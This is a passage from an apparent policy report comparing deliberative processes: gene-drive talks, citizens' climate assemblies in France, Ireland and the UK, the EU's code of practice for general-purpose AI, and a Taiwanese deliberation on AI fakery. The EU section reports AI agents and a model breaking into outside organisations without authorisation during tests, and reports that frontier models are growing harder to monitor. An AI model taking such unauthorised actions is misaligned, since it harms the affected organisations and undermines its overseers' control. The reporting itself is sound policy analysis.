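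Other measures save lives in the meantime. Burkina Faso recorded 32 per cent fewer malaria cases in 2025, the year it expelled the mosquito project, according to TechNet-21's *Burkina Faso records an exceptional 32% decline in malaria cases in 2025*. The government distributed nearly 15 million treated bed nets, gave five rounds of preventive medicine to children and others at risk, and extended vaccination to all 70 health districts. One good year does not prove the decline will last, and health workers have to replace nets and repeat the medicine, whereas a gene drive would maintain itself. Still, the drop makes it hard to present gene drives as the only way to prevent mass death.

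The diplomats bear little of the blame for delay so far. They never banned the research, and it would probably be at much the same stage if they had not met. Because they had not stopped it, they could deliberate in unusually good conditions, with ten years to talk, no idle reactors to pay for and no laboratories waiting to restart. They produced decent guidance, a training plan and a widely shared expectation that researchers will ask communities first. They did not agree on how much risk is acceptable, whose consent counts when a drive would cross a border, or what a country can do if its neighbour goes ahead. More time alone would not have helped much, since the governments that disagreed in 2016 had no deadline and could always put these questions off until the next summit.

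A decision on whether to release gene-drive mosquitoes may be getting closer. Scientists in Tanzania have built one, according to GeneBites. allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026) reports that Dickson Lwetoijera of the Ifakara Health Institute presented the work at a conference in Arusha in June 2026. The team wants to make mosquitoes that can no longer carry the malaria parasite. If it applies to release them, Tanzania will decide, though the country shares land borders with eight others.

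## Citizens' assemblies on climate: France, Ireland and the United Kingdom

In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron of France gave 150 randomly chosen citizens a few months to work out how the country should cut its greenhouse gas emissions, and promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". They had a deadline and a promise of action, unlike the governments that argued over gene drives. The citizens took eight and a half months to produce 149 proposals. Thirteen months later, Parliament passed a law based on some of them, and most of the citizens who graded the government's response were disappointed by it.

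Ireland had already held assemblies on abortion and climate change, and a smaller British climate assembly met during the same months as the French one. Members in all three countries did broadly similar work, but the politicians who received it had made very different commitments.

### The promise and the draw

In November 2018, a planned rise in France's carbon tax, a charge on fuel based on the carbon dioxide it releases, helped set off the *gilets jaunes* (yellow vest) protests. President Macron responded with a national debate and then, in April 2019, announced a Citizens' Convention for Climate. About thirty researchers watched its sessions and described them in Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022), *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy*. They report that Macron promised to send the citizens' measures to a referendum or to parliament, or to enact them directly as regulations,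 and that he wanted ready-to-use texts in return.

In a letter that July, the prime minister gave the citizens a mandate to find measures that would cut emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". The goal was clear, but the task was broader than that of South Korea's panel, which only had to say yes or no to two reactors. The French citizens could propose almost anything that affected how people heat their homes, travel, eat or work.

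Macron could not keep his promise alone, because a French president cannot make parliament pass a law. The prime minister told the members at their first meeting that the government and parliament would still have their say. Yet Macron repeated the promise in January 2020, according to CDURABLE.info's *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2020), and the members took it literally. In a closing statement, the convention defined "without filter" to mean that nobody would reword or adapt the proposals. It would have helped everyone to settle that definition before the work began.

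To find the members, organisers generated 300,000 telephone numbers and spoke to 11,400 people. They selected 190 to match the population by age, sex, education, occupation, region and type of settlement, and 159 eventually counted as participants. Unlike their British counterparts, the organisers did not select for views on climate change. The participants were more concerned about the environment than the average French person, though their general political leanings matched the population's fairly well.

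### Seven sessions in nine months

The members first met on 4 October 2019 at the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an advisory chamber in Paris. They planned to hold six three-day sessions, ending in early February. A transport strike, a seventh session that the members asked for, and the COVID-19 lockdown delayed the end by four months. CESE records that the members handed over their proposals on 21 June 2020. The assembly cost €6.7 million in total, about 50% more than planned.

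Organisers divided the members at random into five groups on housing, transport, food, consumption, and work and production. Each group heard from experts and drafted ideas. Between sessions, facilitators compiled the drafts, a group of 19 technical advisers assessed them, and six lawyers put them into legal language. The members began the next session with the reworked versions. Giraudet and colleagues know of no earlier assembly with lawyers of its own. The final report was 460 pages long.

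In June the members voted on 44 blocks of measures and approved 43. They rejected a cut in the working week from 35 hours to 28, which many considered unrealistic. A proposal to lower the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 kilometres an hour passed with 60 per cent, and every other approved block received at least 85 per cent.

Those majorities were less impressive than they look. Each member had helped to draft only about a fifth of the proposals and had to trust the other groups for the rest. Members voted on the proposals in blocks, so anyone who disliked one measure could oppose it only by rejecting the whole block. The organisers explained the voting rules only a few hours before the vote. The facilitators had also steered the groups towards consensus instead of holding votes during the drafting, so members had few chances to find out where they disagreed.

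### Who wrote the proposals?

The assembly had 25 legal and technical advisers, so its members might simply have approved what the advisers wanted. When the researchers asked members in June what had shaped their opinions, 92 per cent named the outside experts and 74 per cent named the technical advisers. Berghmans (2024), one of the researchers, recalls that from a certain point the citizens relied on the experts to produce the measures.

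The members did push back. Experts suggested making energy-saving home renovations compulsory, and the housing group adopted the idea but added subsidies so that people who could not afford the work would pay nothing. When the technical advisers sent the same group a long draft, members complained that it contained penalties they had never discussed, and had it changed. Near the end, 68 members checked the lawyers' versions of the proposals online and rejected five of the 95.

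Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the citizens chose the ideas and the advisers turned them into detailed proposals. Some measures, such as those on buildings, closely followed expert opinion, while others, such as the speed limit, were far from what most experts had suggested. That seems about right, and the Cambridge residents had relied just as heavily on the NIH guidelines. The weakness was in how the members heard the evidence. Organisers did not consistently distinguish academics from campaigners, and experts who disagreed usually took turns to speak without questioning one another. A co-chair of the committee that ran the Convention also spoke as an expert.

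That committee had also narrowed the subject by building all five groups around energy demand, so the members spent little time on how France should produce energy, including the future of nuclear power.

Landemore, the political theorist who wants an assembly to set the pace of frontier AI, sees the French case as proof that citizens can do more than advise. She discusses it in DemNext's *Politics Without Politicians*, where she warns that purely advisory assemblies will be "too weak". With Théophile Pénigaud, she argues that the Convention's members acted as lawmakers in practice, though not in law. The members did draft and amend proposals much as a parliament does, but they could not pass them and had to hand them to a government that could rewrite them.

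### Why the carbon tax disappeared

In the first session, 72 of the 136 members who answered a survey supported raising the carbon tax. At the start of the second session, support was high if the revenue went to measures against climate change. The organisers then invited economists to discuss the tax with the full assembly. A few members interrupted angrily, saying they had not come to make up for the government's failures. One cited a question in the researchers' survey as proof that somebody was steering members towards the tax. The researchers reread the questionnaire and reworded a few questions that they decided could seem biased.

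The members never took up the subject again. By June, 57 per cent of those voting favoured waiting five years before discussing an increase, and 28 per cent opposed waiting.

A handful of furious people ended the discussion of a carbon tax, which about half the members had supported three weeks earlier, and the facilitators did not reopen it. So the decision to leave out the tax did not come from weighing the arguments. One can still see it as healthy independence, since many people suspected Macron of setting up the Convention to get his tax back, and the members had good reason to think that the tax would provoke more protests. But it was a serious omission, because a carbon tax affects almost every use of fossil fuel and the members had to replace it with dozens of narrower rules.

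### A target without a calculation

When the members voted, nobody had worked out whether the proposals would meet the 40 per cent target. Berghmans explains that it was impossible to tell because the organisers had not built an assessment of the measures into the process. The technical advisers rated the likely effect of each measure on a rough scale from low to high, and the members received these ratings only days before the final vote. Nobody systematically checked how the measures would affect rich and poor households, although the mandate had asked for social justice.

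The advisers estimated that the 149 measures would cost around €6 billion a year. IDDRI, a French think tank on sustainable development, called the package coherent and ambitious. It told critics who found nothing new in the package that inventing solutions was not the main challenge. The assembly's members had often asked experts why nobody was carrying out the most ambitious measures already under discussion.

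The government published the first official estimate in February 2021, in an impact study accompanying its climate bill. It estimated that the measures would achieve between half and two-thirds of the target. The High Council on Climate, an independent advisory body, thought the figure was lower. Both were assessing the government's version of the package. Nobody had calculated the effect of the citizens' original, so it is impossible to say how much of the shortfall came from the government's changes, and members who accused ministers of missing the target could not show that their own proposals would have met it.

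More modelling during the process would have cost money and taken perhaps another month or two. A cheaper solution would have been to give each group its own share of the target and tell it after every session how close its drafts came to meeting that share. The groups could then have seen how much further they would fall short if they dropped a measure such as the carbon tax, while they still had time to find a replacement.

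### What happened to "without filter"

A week after the final session, Macron received the members at the Élysée Palace and accepted 146 of the 149 proposals. He vetoed the lower speed limit, a 4 per cent tax on company dividends to pay for climate measures, and a change to the preamble of the constitution, which he feared would put nature above people's freedoms. *Recommendations of the French Climate Assembly* (Baumann, 2020) reports that 76 per cent of the members had voted for the constitutional change.

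The larger changes came later and attracted less attention. Ministers reworked the remaining proposals into a single bill. By December 2020 a network of French climate groups had complained that the government had delayed or weakened the most important ones, CDURABLE.info reported. The government introduced the bill on 10 February 2021. Nine Convention members spoke at the committee's first hearing on it, according to a record by the Assemblée nationale (2021), the lower house of parliament. Members of the house then proposed more than 7,000 amendments. Parliament passed the law on 20 July 2021, and a year later ministers still had to issue many of the decrees it needed to take effect.

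The members had also asked for a referendum on adding environmental protection to Article 1 of the constitution, which 85 per cent of them supported. Macron agreed, but both houses of parliament first had to approve the same wording, and the Senate would not accept the government's. He abandoned the plan in July 2021. Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars, described the referendum as one of the two outcomes meant to be most visible. The other was the climate law, which critics said had dropped or weakened many of the proposals.

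The citizens had turned down an easier way to bypass parliament. The prime minister's letter allowed them to request a referendum on their ordinary proposals too, if the president agreed, and people who helped run the Convention encouraged them to do so. Between 60 and 80 per cent of the members voted against the idea. Some argued that the public had not studied the subject and would vote for or against Macron rather than on the proposals, and others dreaded having to campaign.

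The members may have misjudged the public. In surveys of about a thousand people each, every measure tested from the list for a possible referendum had more than 65 per cent support. Support might have fallen during a campaign, and Macron could have refused to hold the vote. Still, the members' reasoning was awkward for a body whose authority came from resembling the public.

### A carbon label and an advertising ban

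Two of the consumption group's proposals show how hard it is to say what the government "adopted". One was for companies to display a carbon score on their products, and the other was to ban advertising for products above a certain level of emissions.

The first proposal survived fairly well. The 2021 law provides for an environmental label that will become compulsory for one category of goods at a time, after trials of up to five years. But the label's effect depends on when it becomes compulsory. In a table, advisers to the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2021) explain that a compulsory label pushes a whole industry to improve, because no company wants a bad grade. Energy labels had influenced manufacturers more than shoppers. A voluntary trial puts much less pressure on companies, since those with the worst scores can stay out.

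The advertising ban fared worse. The advisers noted that the bill did not ban advertising for goods above a threshold. It proposed criteria for identifying the goods with the most excessive impact *in their category*, so that consumers could be told about them. That wording protects categories in which every product pollutes heavily. The final law banned advertising for fossil fuels and, from 2028, for the most polluting new cars, but most of the advertising the citizens had wanted to ban stayed legal.

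### How many proposals became policy?

The published counts vary widely. *What went wrong with the French climate convention* looked at the bill and the government's own regulations in 2021 and found that the government had accepted 10 per cent of the proposals unchanged and 37 per cent with modifications. In *What to learn from three French Citizens' Assemblies?*, Bourdeaud and Ollivier, two campaigners for democratic reform, counted 15 proposals that the government had effectively carried out. The most recent evaluation, *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025), is more favourable.

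| Source | Stage | In full | Modified | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macron's announcement | June 2020 | 98% promised | – | 2% vetoed |
| *What went wrong with the French climate convention* | 2021 bill and regulations | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Bourdeaud and Ollivier | Effective implementation | about 10% | – | – |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

Part of the difference is due to timing. The 2025 evaluation could include measures that the government adopted after the law, while the 2021 count covered only its first response. The rest depends mainly on what counts as a modified proposal. The carbon label could count as a success or a compromise, and on a generous reading the advertising rules could count as a modified version of the ban. The percentages also give every measure equal weight, so one on food education counts as much as the renovation of millions of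 homes.

The 2025 figures deserve some caution because a network that promotes climate assemblies published them, but the evaluation also includes findings that reflect poorly on the government. Ministers preferred proposals that offered incentives to ones that imposed rules. They also responded better to detailed proposals, which suggests that the lawyers' help was useful, although members may have written the most detail where officials had already done much of the work. Some proposals had not been part of the political debate before the Convention met. On balance, the Convention had more influence than its early critics thought, though far less than Macron had promised.

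The members gave their own verdict in an extra session in February 2021, after their advisers had explained what the bill did with each proposal. On a scale from 0 to 10, they gave these average grades:

- 3.3 for the government's response to their proposals
- 2.5 for how far that response would achieve the 40 per cent cut fairly
- 6.0 for the Convention's contribution to fighting climate change
- 7.6 for how much citizens' assemblies can improve democracy

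About 20 members gave zeros regardless of what the advisers had found, apparently in protest. Without their scores, the average for the government's response would still have been only about 4.2.

*The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) calls the affair a cautionary tale of a state making a promise it cannot keep. Macron could have made a smaller promise, to put each proposal to parliament in the citizens' own words, next to the government's version, and to explain every difference. Members of parliament could still have rejected the citizens' text, but everyone could have seen who had changed what.

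### Ireland's two questions

The Irish government made no such promise to the 99 citizens and one judge who formed its Citizens' Assembly in October 2016. Parliament had given them a list of subjects, starting with the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. They studied the ban over five weekends and voted in April 2017 to replace it, and 64 per cent favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee examined their report and reached broadly similar conclusions. In May 2018, 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the ban.

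That referendum was legally binding, as every vote to amend the Irish constitution is. The assembly had no power of its own, but changing the ban required a referendum anyway, so a public vote was the obvious next step for the citizens' recommendation. The question was also narrow enough for a voter to understand, and politicians had avoided it for decades because it was sure to make them enemies. In *Climate Assemblies*, a report for the European network of people who run and study such assemblies, Smith (2024) thinks they work best on questions like this, where the trade-offs are clear and politicians are unable or unwilling to act.

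Referendums that follow citizens' assemblies do not always pass. Giraudet and colleagues count three referendums after the early Irish assemblies, and voters agreed with the assembly members in two. In March 2024 voters heavily rejected two further amendments, on family and care, that had grown out of an assembly on gender equality. The government had changed that assembly's wording, so it is hard to tell whether voters were rejecting the assembly's ideas or the government's.

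The Irish assembly that had dealt with abortion spent only two weekends on climate change, in the autumn of 2017. It made 13 recommendations, compared with France's 149. Eighty per cent of its members said they would pay higher taxes on carbon-intensive activities if the state spared the poorest households and spent the money on the transition. The French members liked a similar idea before their discussion collapsed. Ireland later wrote yearly increases in its carbon tax into law.

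A special parliamentary committee then took up the recommendations and reported to the government. Smith writes that Ireland's 2020 climate bill included most of them, and that parliament made the committee permanent. It took almost four years to get from the first climate weekend to a law, but the committee gave legislators from several parties a reason to study the recommendations and endorse them. French legislators, who received a finished government bill, had no such reason. Some of them saw the Convention as one more way for the president to bypass them.

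### The British assembly

Parliamentary committees commissioned Climate Assembly UK, whereas governments set up most other climate assemblies (Smith, 2023, *Climate assemblies*). Nobody had promised to act on its recommendations. Its 108 members considered how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050, a target that was already law. They met over six weekends between January and May 2020, moving online when the pandemic arrived, and published their report that September.

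A Carnegie Endowment comparison (2020) found that the French assembly had nearly ten times the budget of the British one and behaved like a political chamber, while the British assembly existed to inform one. The British members therefore had less to be disappointed about, but ministers had no duty to respond.

The Climate Change Committee, a statutory body that advises the government on emissions, still used the report when it prepared its sixth carbon budget, a legal limit on emissions over five years. Parliament approved that limit in June 2021, a month before France passed its climate law. The British assembly was not as influential as the French one, though, because the committee would have recommended a strict limit anyway and used the citizens' views mainly to judge which ways of meeting it people would accept. But the committee was legally required to give its advice by a set date,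 so at least one body needed the citizens' work when it arrived.

| Assembly | First meeting | Time to an answer | Time to legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, climate | October 2019 | 8½ months | 21½ months to the passage of a law |
| Ireland, abortion | October 2016 | 6 months | 19 months to a binding referendum |
| Ireland, climate | September 2017 | 5 weeks | 46 months to a law |
| UK, climate | January 2020 | 7½ months | None of its own |

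### What assemblies usually take and cost

These times are fairly typical. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tracked 716 exercises with randomly selected citizens between 1979 and 2023, involving more than 80,000 people, according to its *Citizen participation and deliberation*. Of the 148 that took place between 2021 and 2023, 41 per cent were about the environment and 70 per cent were local or regional. DemNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* puts the worldwide total at over 1,000. DemNext, which promotes assemblies, concedes that they are slow, need a lot of resources and are hard to run on a larger scale.

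*Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (CAST, 2025) reports that national climate assemblies usually have 100 to 150 members. Smith finds that the well-funded ones meet for six to eight weekends. Organisers spread these over several months because members have jobs and families. The Dutch assembly of 2025, for example, ran from January to June. Meeting more often would shorten the process, but fewer people could take part, and advisers would have less time to check the drafts between sessions. In France, almost fourteen months passed between Macron's announcement and the citizens' answer, including more than five months of preparation before the members met.

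Assemblies can therefore produce recommendations within a year, often within six to nine months. Getting a government to act on them is harder. CAST, a British research centre on climate and society, reviewed the academic literature and concluded that few national climate assemblies have had a clear effect on policy. Ministries often have no procedure for dealing with the recommendations, and many politicians see assemblies as a threat to their own role, though politicians who have sat in one tend to view them more favourably. Smith adds that assemblies have more influence when a president, prime minister or mayor both commissions them and responds to their recommendations, and that many have had to cover all of climate policy in too little time.

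Governments also hesitate because of what the assemblies recommend. Smith finds that in nearly every national case, the citizens' proposals went well beyond existing policy, for instance by restricting flights or discouraging meat, and that citizens were readier than governments to use rules instead of incentives. This could mean that politicians underestimate what people would accept after studying the problem. It could also mean that members find it easier to recommend unpopular measures because they don't have to win an election. Both are probably true, and only a later vote or a law that people obey can show which matters more in a given case.

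Some cities have tried to improve follow-up on assemblies' recommendations by making the assemblies permanent. Brussels's assembly chooses its own subjects and checks what the government does with its recommendations. France still uses temporary assemblies but asks less of them. CESE hosted a second convention, on the end of life, which reported in April 2023 after four months. Most of its members wanted to legalise some form of assisted dying, and the National Assembly first passed a bill to do so two years later. When a third convention, on how schools organise children's time, opened in 2025, its chair told members that they would not be writing the law.

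## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2024–2026

Thirteen experts wrote the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Their job was to supply the technical detail for an existing law by a fixed date. Between September 2024 and July 2025 they published three drafts and a final text, with comments from about a thousand companies, campaign groups, academics and officials. The process is the fullest test so far of whether a multi-stakeholder forum can write technical rules for frontier AI by a deadline.

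### What the AI Act left open

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It requires every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Companies with the most powerful models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model is this powerful if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

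The Act does not specify which evaluations are good enough. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, traces this to a 36-hour negotiation in December 2023, when legislators weakened most of the binding duties on these models and left important safeguards to a voluntary code. Legislators also had a practical reason to leave the detail out. A test written into the Act in 2023 might have been useless by August 2025, when the duties began to apply, and standards bodies often need years to agree on a technical standard. The European Commission, the EU's executive, told companies in its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) that they could rely on the code until such a standard existed.

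The code creates no duties beyond those in the Act, according to a European Commission Q&A. A company that signs the code can show that it obeys the Act by following the code, and the Commission will concentrate on checking that it does so. A company that refuses to sign has to prove by other means that it obeys the Act. The code binds only its signatories, but unlike the White House accord, it is backed by a law that applies to everyone who offers these models in the EU.

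The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August, the Commission could write common rules itself. That gave companies a good reason to take part, since they would have had less influence over the Commission's rules.

### Thirteen authors and a thousand commenters

The Commission's AI Office appointed the thirteen experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The others covered assessing systemic risks, reducing them through technical safeguards, and managing them within companies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the group on technical safeguards.

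Nearly 1,000 people joined the online opening plenary. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, participants could then comment on each draft in meetings or send written comments within two weeks, and companies that build models also had separate workshops with the chairs. The experts received more than 1,600 written submissions in total. Participants could object but could not block anything, unlike the governments that negotiate over gene drives by consensus.

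| Date | Event | Weeks since the opening plenary |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Opening plenary | – |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | 6 |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | 11 |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | 23 |
| 2 May 2025 | Deadline in the Act | 31 |
| 10 July 2025 | Final code | 40 |
| 2 August 2025 | The Act's duties for these models begin | 44 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce them | 96 |

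Deciding on the code took just over nine months, and the code was ten weeks late. The third draft had already been about three weeks late, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Even so, the drafters were rushed. They published the second draft only five weeks after the first, which had drawn 354 written submissions. In an opening note to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they warned readers not to treat unchanged passages as settled, because "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some people praised the process as inclusive but saw its speed and technical difficulty as barriers.

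The delay left companies three weeks to read the final text before their duties began. But the code did not have to go through any parliament, as the French citizens' climate proposals did. The Commission and a board of national representatives only had to confirm that it was adequate.

### How illegal discrimination left the compulsory list

The drafters had to decide which risks a company must look for in every powerful model. Their second draft divided the risks into two tiers. Companies would have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which included nuclear risks, loss of human oversight and large-scale illegal discrimination. The draft listed other risks, such as those to democracy or the environment, only for consideration.

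Google and Microsoft both asked for illegal discrimination to move to the optional tier. Corporate Europe Observatory saw the confidential papers they had sent to EU governments and found that the requests were worded identically. The third draft made the change, so a company would have to check for discrimination only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to the abilities of the most powerful models. The final code names four compulsory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

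There was a reasonable argument for the change. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, said that the list should reflect risks that developers can effectively reduce in the model itself. Discrimination often depends on what an employer or a bank does with a model, and a small model can discriminate as badly as a large one. Against the change, CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the Act's own definition of systemic risk covers fundamental rights and that its preamble mentions harmful bias. Members of the European Parliament complained that the drafts were rewriting a law legislators had already agreed, and called this a "dangerous, undemocratic move", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

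A code cannot legally narrow the Act, but the members had a point in practice. The Commission checks signatories mainly against the code, so a risk that is only optional there will probably get less attention. The companies also assumed that somebody would check for discrimination later, when an employer or a bank uses the model. The Act requires such checks for systems used in areas like hiring, but the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai (2026) reports that the EU has postponed those duties to December 2027. Until then, neither set of rules guarantees a check for discrimination.

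### Testing by outsiders

The companies had less success opposing compulsory outside testing. The first draft asked them to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*. According to the industry paper, compulsory outside assessments went against the Act's approach, could expose trade secrets and would create bottlenecks. Industry lobbyists added that there were few qualified assessors and that the Act lets companies choose internal testing.

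Qualified assessors were in short supply, and the think tank interface saw this as a reason to require outside assessment by default. It argued that new evaluation organisations would be more likely to enter the market if they could count on demand. Under its proposal, a company would be exempt only if it had searched for four weeks and found nobody qualified.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the safeguards had weakened considerably since the first draft, but it welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* notes that industry bodies still called the assessments "burdensome".

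The final code is close to what interface proposed. Independent evaluators must test a powerful model for systemic risks unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or the company cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days. The second exception is well drafted, because it allows for the shortage of evaluators and will matter less as more set up. The first is weaker, since it relies initially on the company's own comparison.

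### Did the companies have privileged access?

In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. They did in the plenary, but the developers had more access to the code's drafters than anyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the Commission approved nearly 400 organisations and that about 350 of them could not attend the developers' workshops. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited to the workshops. In the large meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and the AI Office usually considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments, and could respond to speakers only with emojis.

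Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. A participant from Article 19, a free-expression group, said organisers told them only minor changes were still possible. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (June 2025) accused the Commission of again giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process.

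The European Commission's defence, in *First workshop with general-purpose AI model providers*, was that the code was mainly addressed to these companies. A better defence is that only they know how they build and test their models, how long an evaluation takes and what an outside tester might leak. Without this information, the code's drafters could easily have written rules that nobody could follow.

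That is a good reason for separate meetings about evaluation and security, but a poor one for giving the companies extra influence over discrimination or copyright, where they had interests to defend and little special knowledge. Yet they seem to have gained most on those subjects. The second draft would have required them to investigate the copyright status of datasets they obtained from others, while the third only required them to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

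None of this proves that lobbying caused the changes, since the drafters may have found the companies' arguments convincing. Outsiders had no way to tell. The European Commission's *Participate in the drawing-up of the first General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had said that the AI Office would make the discussions transparent, for instance by sharing minutes with all participants, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said they never received any. Sharing minutes would have taken little effort and would have let critics check the companies' factual claims before the drafters relied on them.

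The consultants who helped run the process also had business ties to model developers. Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group prepared a complaint about this to the European Ombudsman, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025). An academic whom the campaigners consulted said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

Even with better access for everyone else, the companies would have had a strong bargaining position, because they could refuse to sign. One civil society participant said the code would be "a joke" if the companies refused, so the drafters had to concede enough to get them to sign.

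### Who signed

Most of the companies eventually signed the code. The first list of signatories had 26 names, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Meta refused, saying that the code restricted innovation and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright provisions an overreach.

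In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 full signatories. By September the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, as eight little-known organisations had left and one had joined. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI remained. None of the leading Chinese developers appears on either list, so the Commission will have to judge their models directly against the Act, as it will Meta's.

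During the first year the Commission could not fine companies, and it promised to treat signatories who fell short of the code as acting in good faith. This was sensible because companies had three weeks' notice of the final text, but it also meant that they faced no outside checks backed by the threat of fines until August 2026.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, wanted to know how companies would stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored models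 after release. The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. Many developers had published only sketchy summaries of their training data, and some none at all.

That summer's attacks were a harder case. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had signed the code. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, Yicai reports.

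OpenAI and Anthropic both handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. By early December it was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company that has broken the rules could be fined up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. The Commission would publicly confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

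The outcome of the investigations may depend on whether the Act applies to these attacks, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers this. If those lawyers are right, the Act does not cover the stage of development at which the worst known incidents have occurred.

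The Commission also has to check whether companies do what they say. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, days before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its practices matched the code. Uuk summarises an open letter objecting that the Act's most demanding duties rest on such declarations and calling on the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

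The Commission has the legal tools but few staff to use them. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, allows it to appoint independent experts and require a company to give access to a model. Earlier in 2026, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 of the office's staff worked on AI safety.

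### Did the models outrun the text?

AI development continued while the code was being drafted. During that time, the US government's mission to the EU proposed that the EU pause the AI Act, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

The code's list of compulsory risks has aged fairly well, since it included loss of control a year before the Hugging Face attack. The first draft also listed the use of models to automate AI research as a separate risk. The final code treats it only as one possible route to losing control and as an ability that companies should consider. That seems too little emphasis now that AI helps to build its successors. The Act's panel of 60 independent experts held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about loss of control, the monitoring of models and recursive self-improvement, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

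Testing methods are a bigger worry. The code often sets state-of-the-art practice as the standard without prescribing a technique, so its drafters did not have to predict which tests would work in 2026. But this flexibility helps only if the best available tests are good enough. The Commission's November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic also covered reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If those reports are correct, a company could follow the best available practice and still not know what its model is doing.

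The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, whereas NIH promised to review its 1976 rules on recombinant DNA every year, though that field moved more slowly. Companies are still working out what parts of the code mean. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published fifteen months after the code, analyses a single commitment about who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk.

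A few more months of drafting might have produced clearer wording and given campaign groups time to read the drafts properly. The extra time would not have settled whether the Act covers a model that attacks other organisations during a test. The drafters had no power to decide that, because a code can explain the Act's duties but not extend them.

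## Citizen deliberation on AI, from Taiwan in 2024 to the proposals of 2026

On 23 March 2024, 447 people in Taiwan spent an afternoon in online groups discussing how internet platforms should deal with AI-generated falsehoods. Less than four months later, the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires platforms to remove scam ads and to label deepfakes (realistic AI-made images or recordings of real people) in the ads they carry. The EU's code of practice took nine months, and it only added detail to an existing law. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's minister of digital affairs at the time, describes the process as going "from broad listening to law in two months" and tells audiences that they can do it too. This was impressively fast, but the government had begun much of the work before the citizens met.

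### One afternoon online

Scammers had been buying advertisements that used the names of famous people, such as Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, to sell fake investments. Tang's ministry was under pressure to act. Taipei Times (2024) reported that, two weeks before the assembly, an opposition legislator confronted Tang about a 30 per cent rise in fraud cases, from 29,500 in 2022 to about 38,000 in 2023.

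The ministry texted its invitation to discuss online fakery to 200,000 random telephone numbers. The texts came from 111, a number that, according to a ministry progress report, government agencies had begun using in September 2023 so that people could recognise their messages as genuine.

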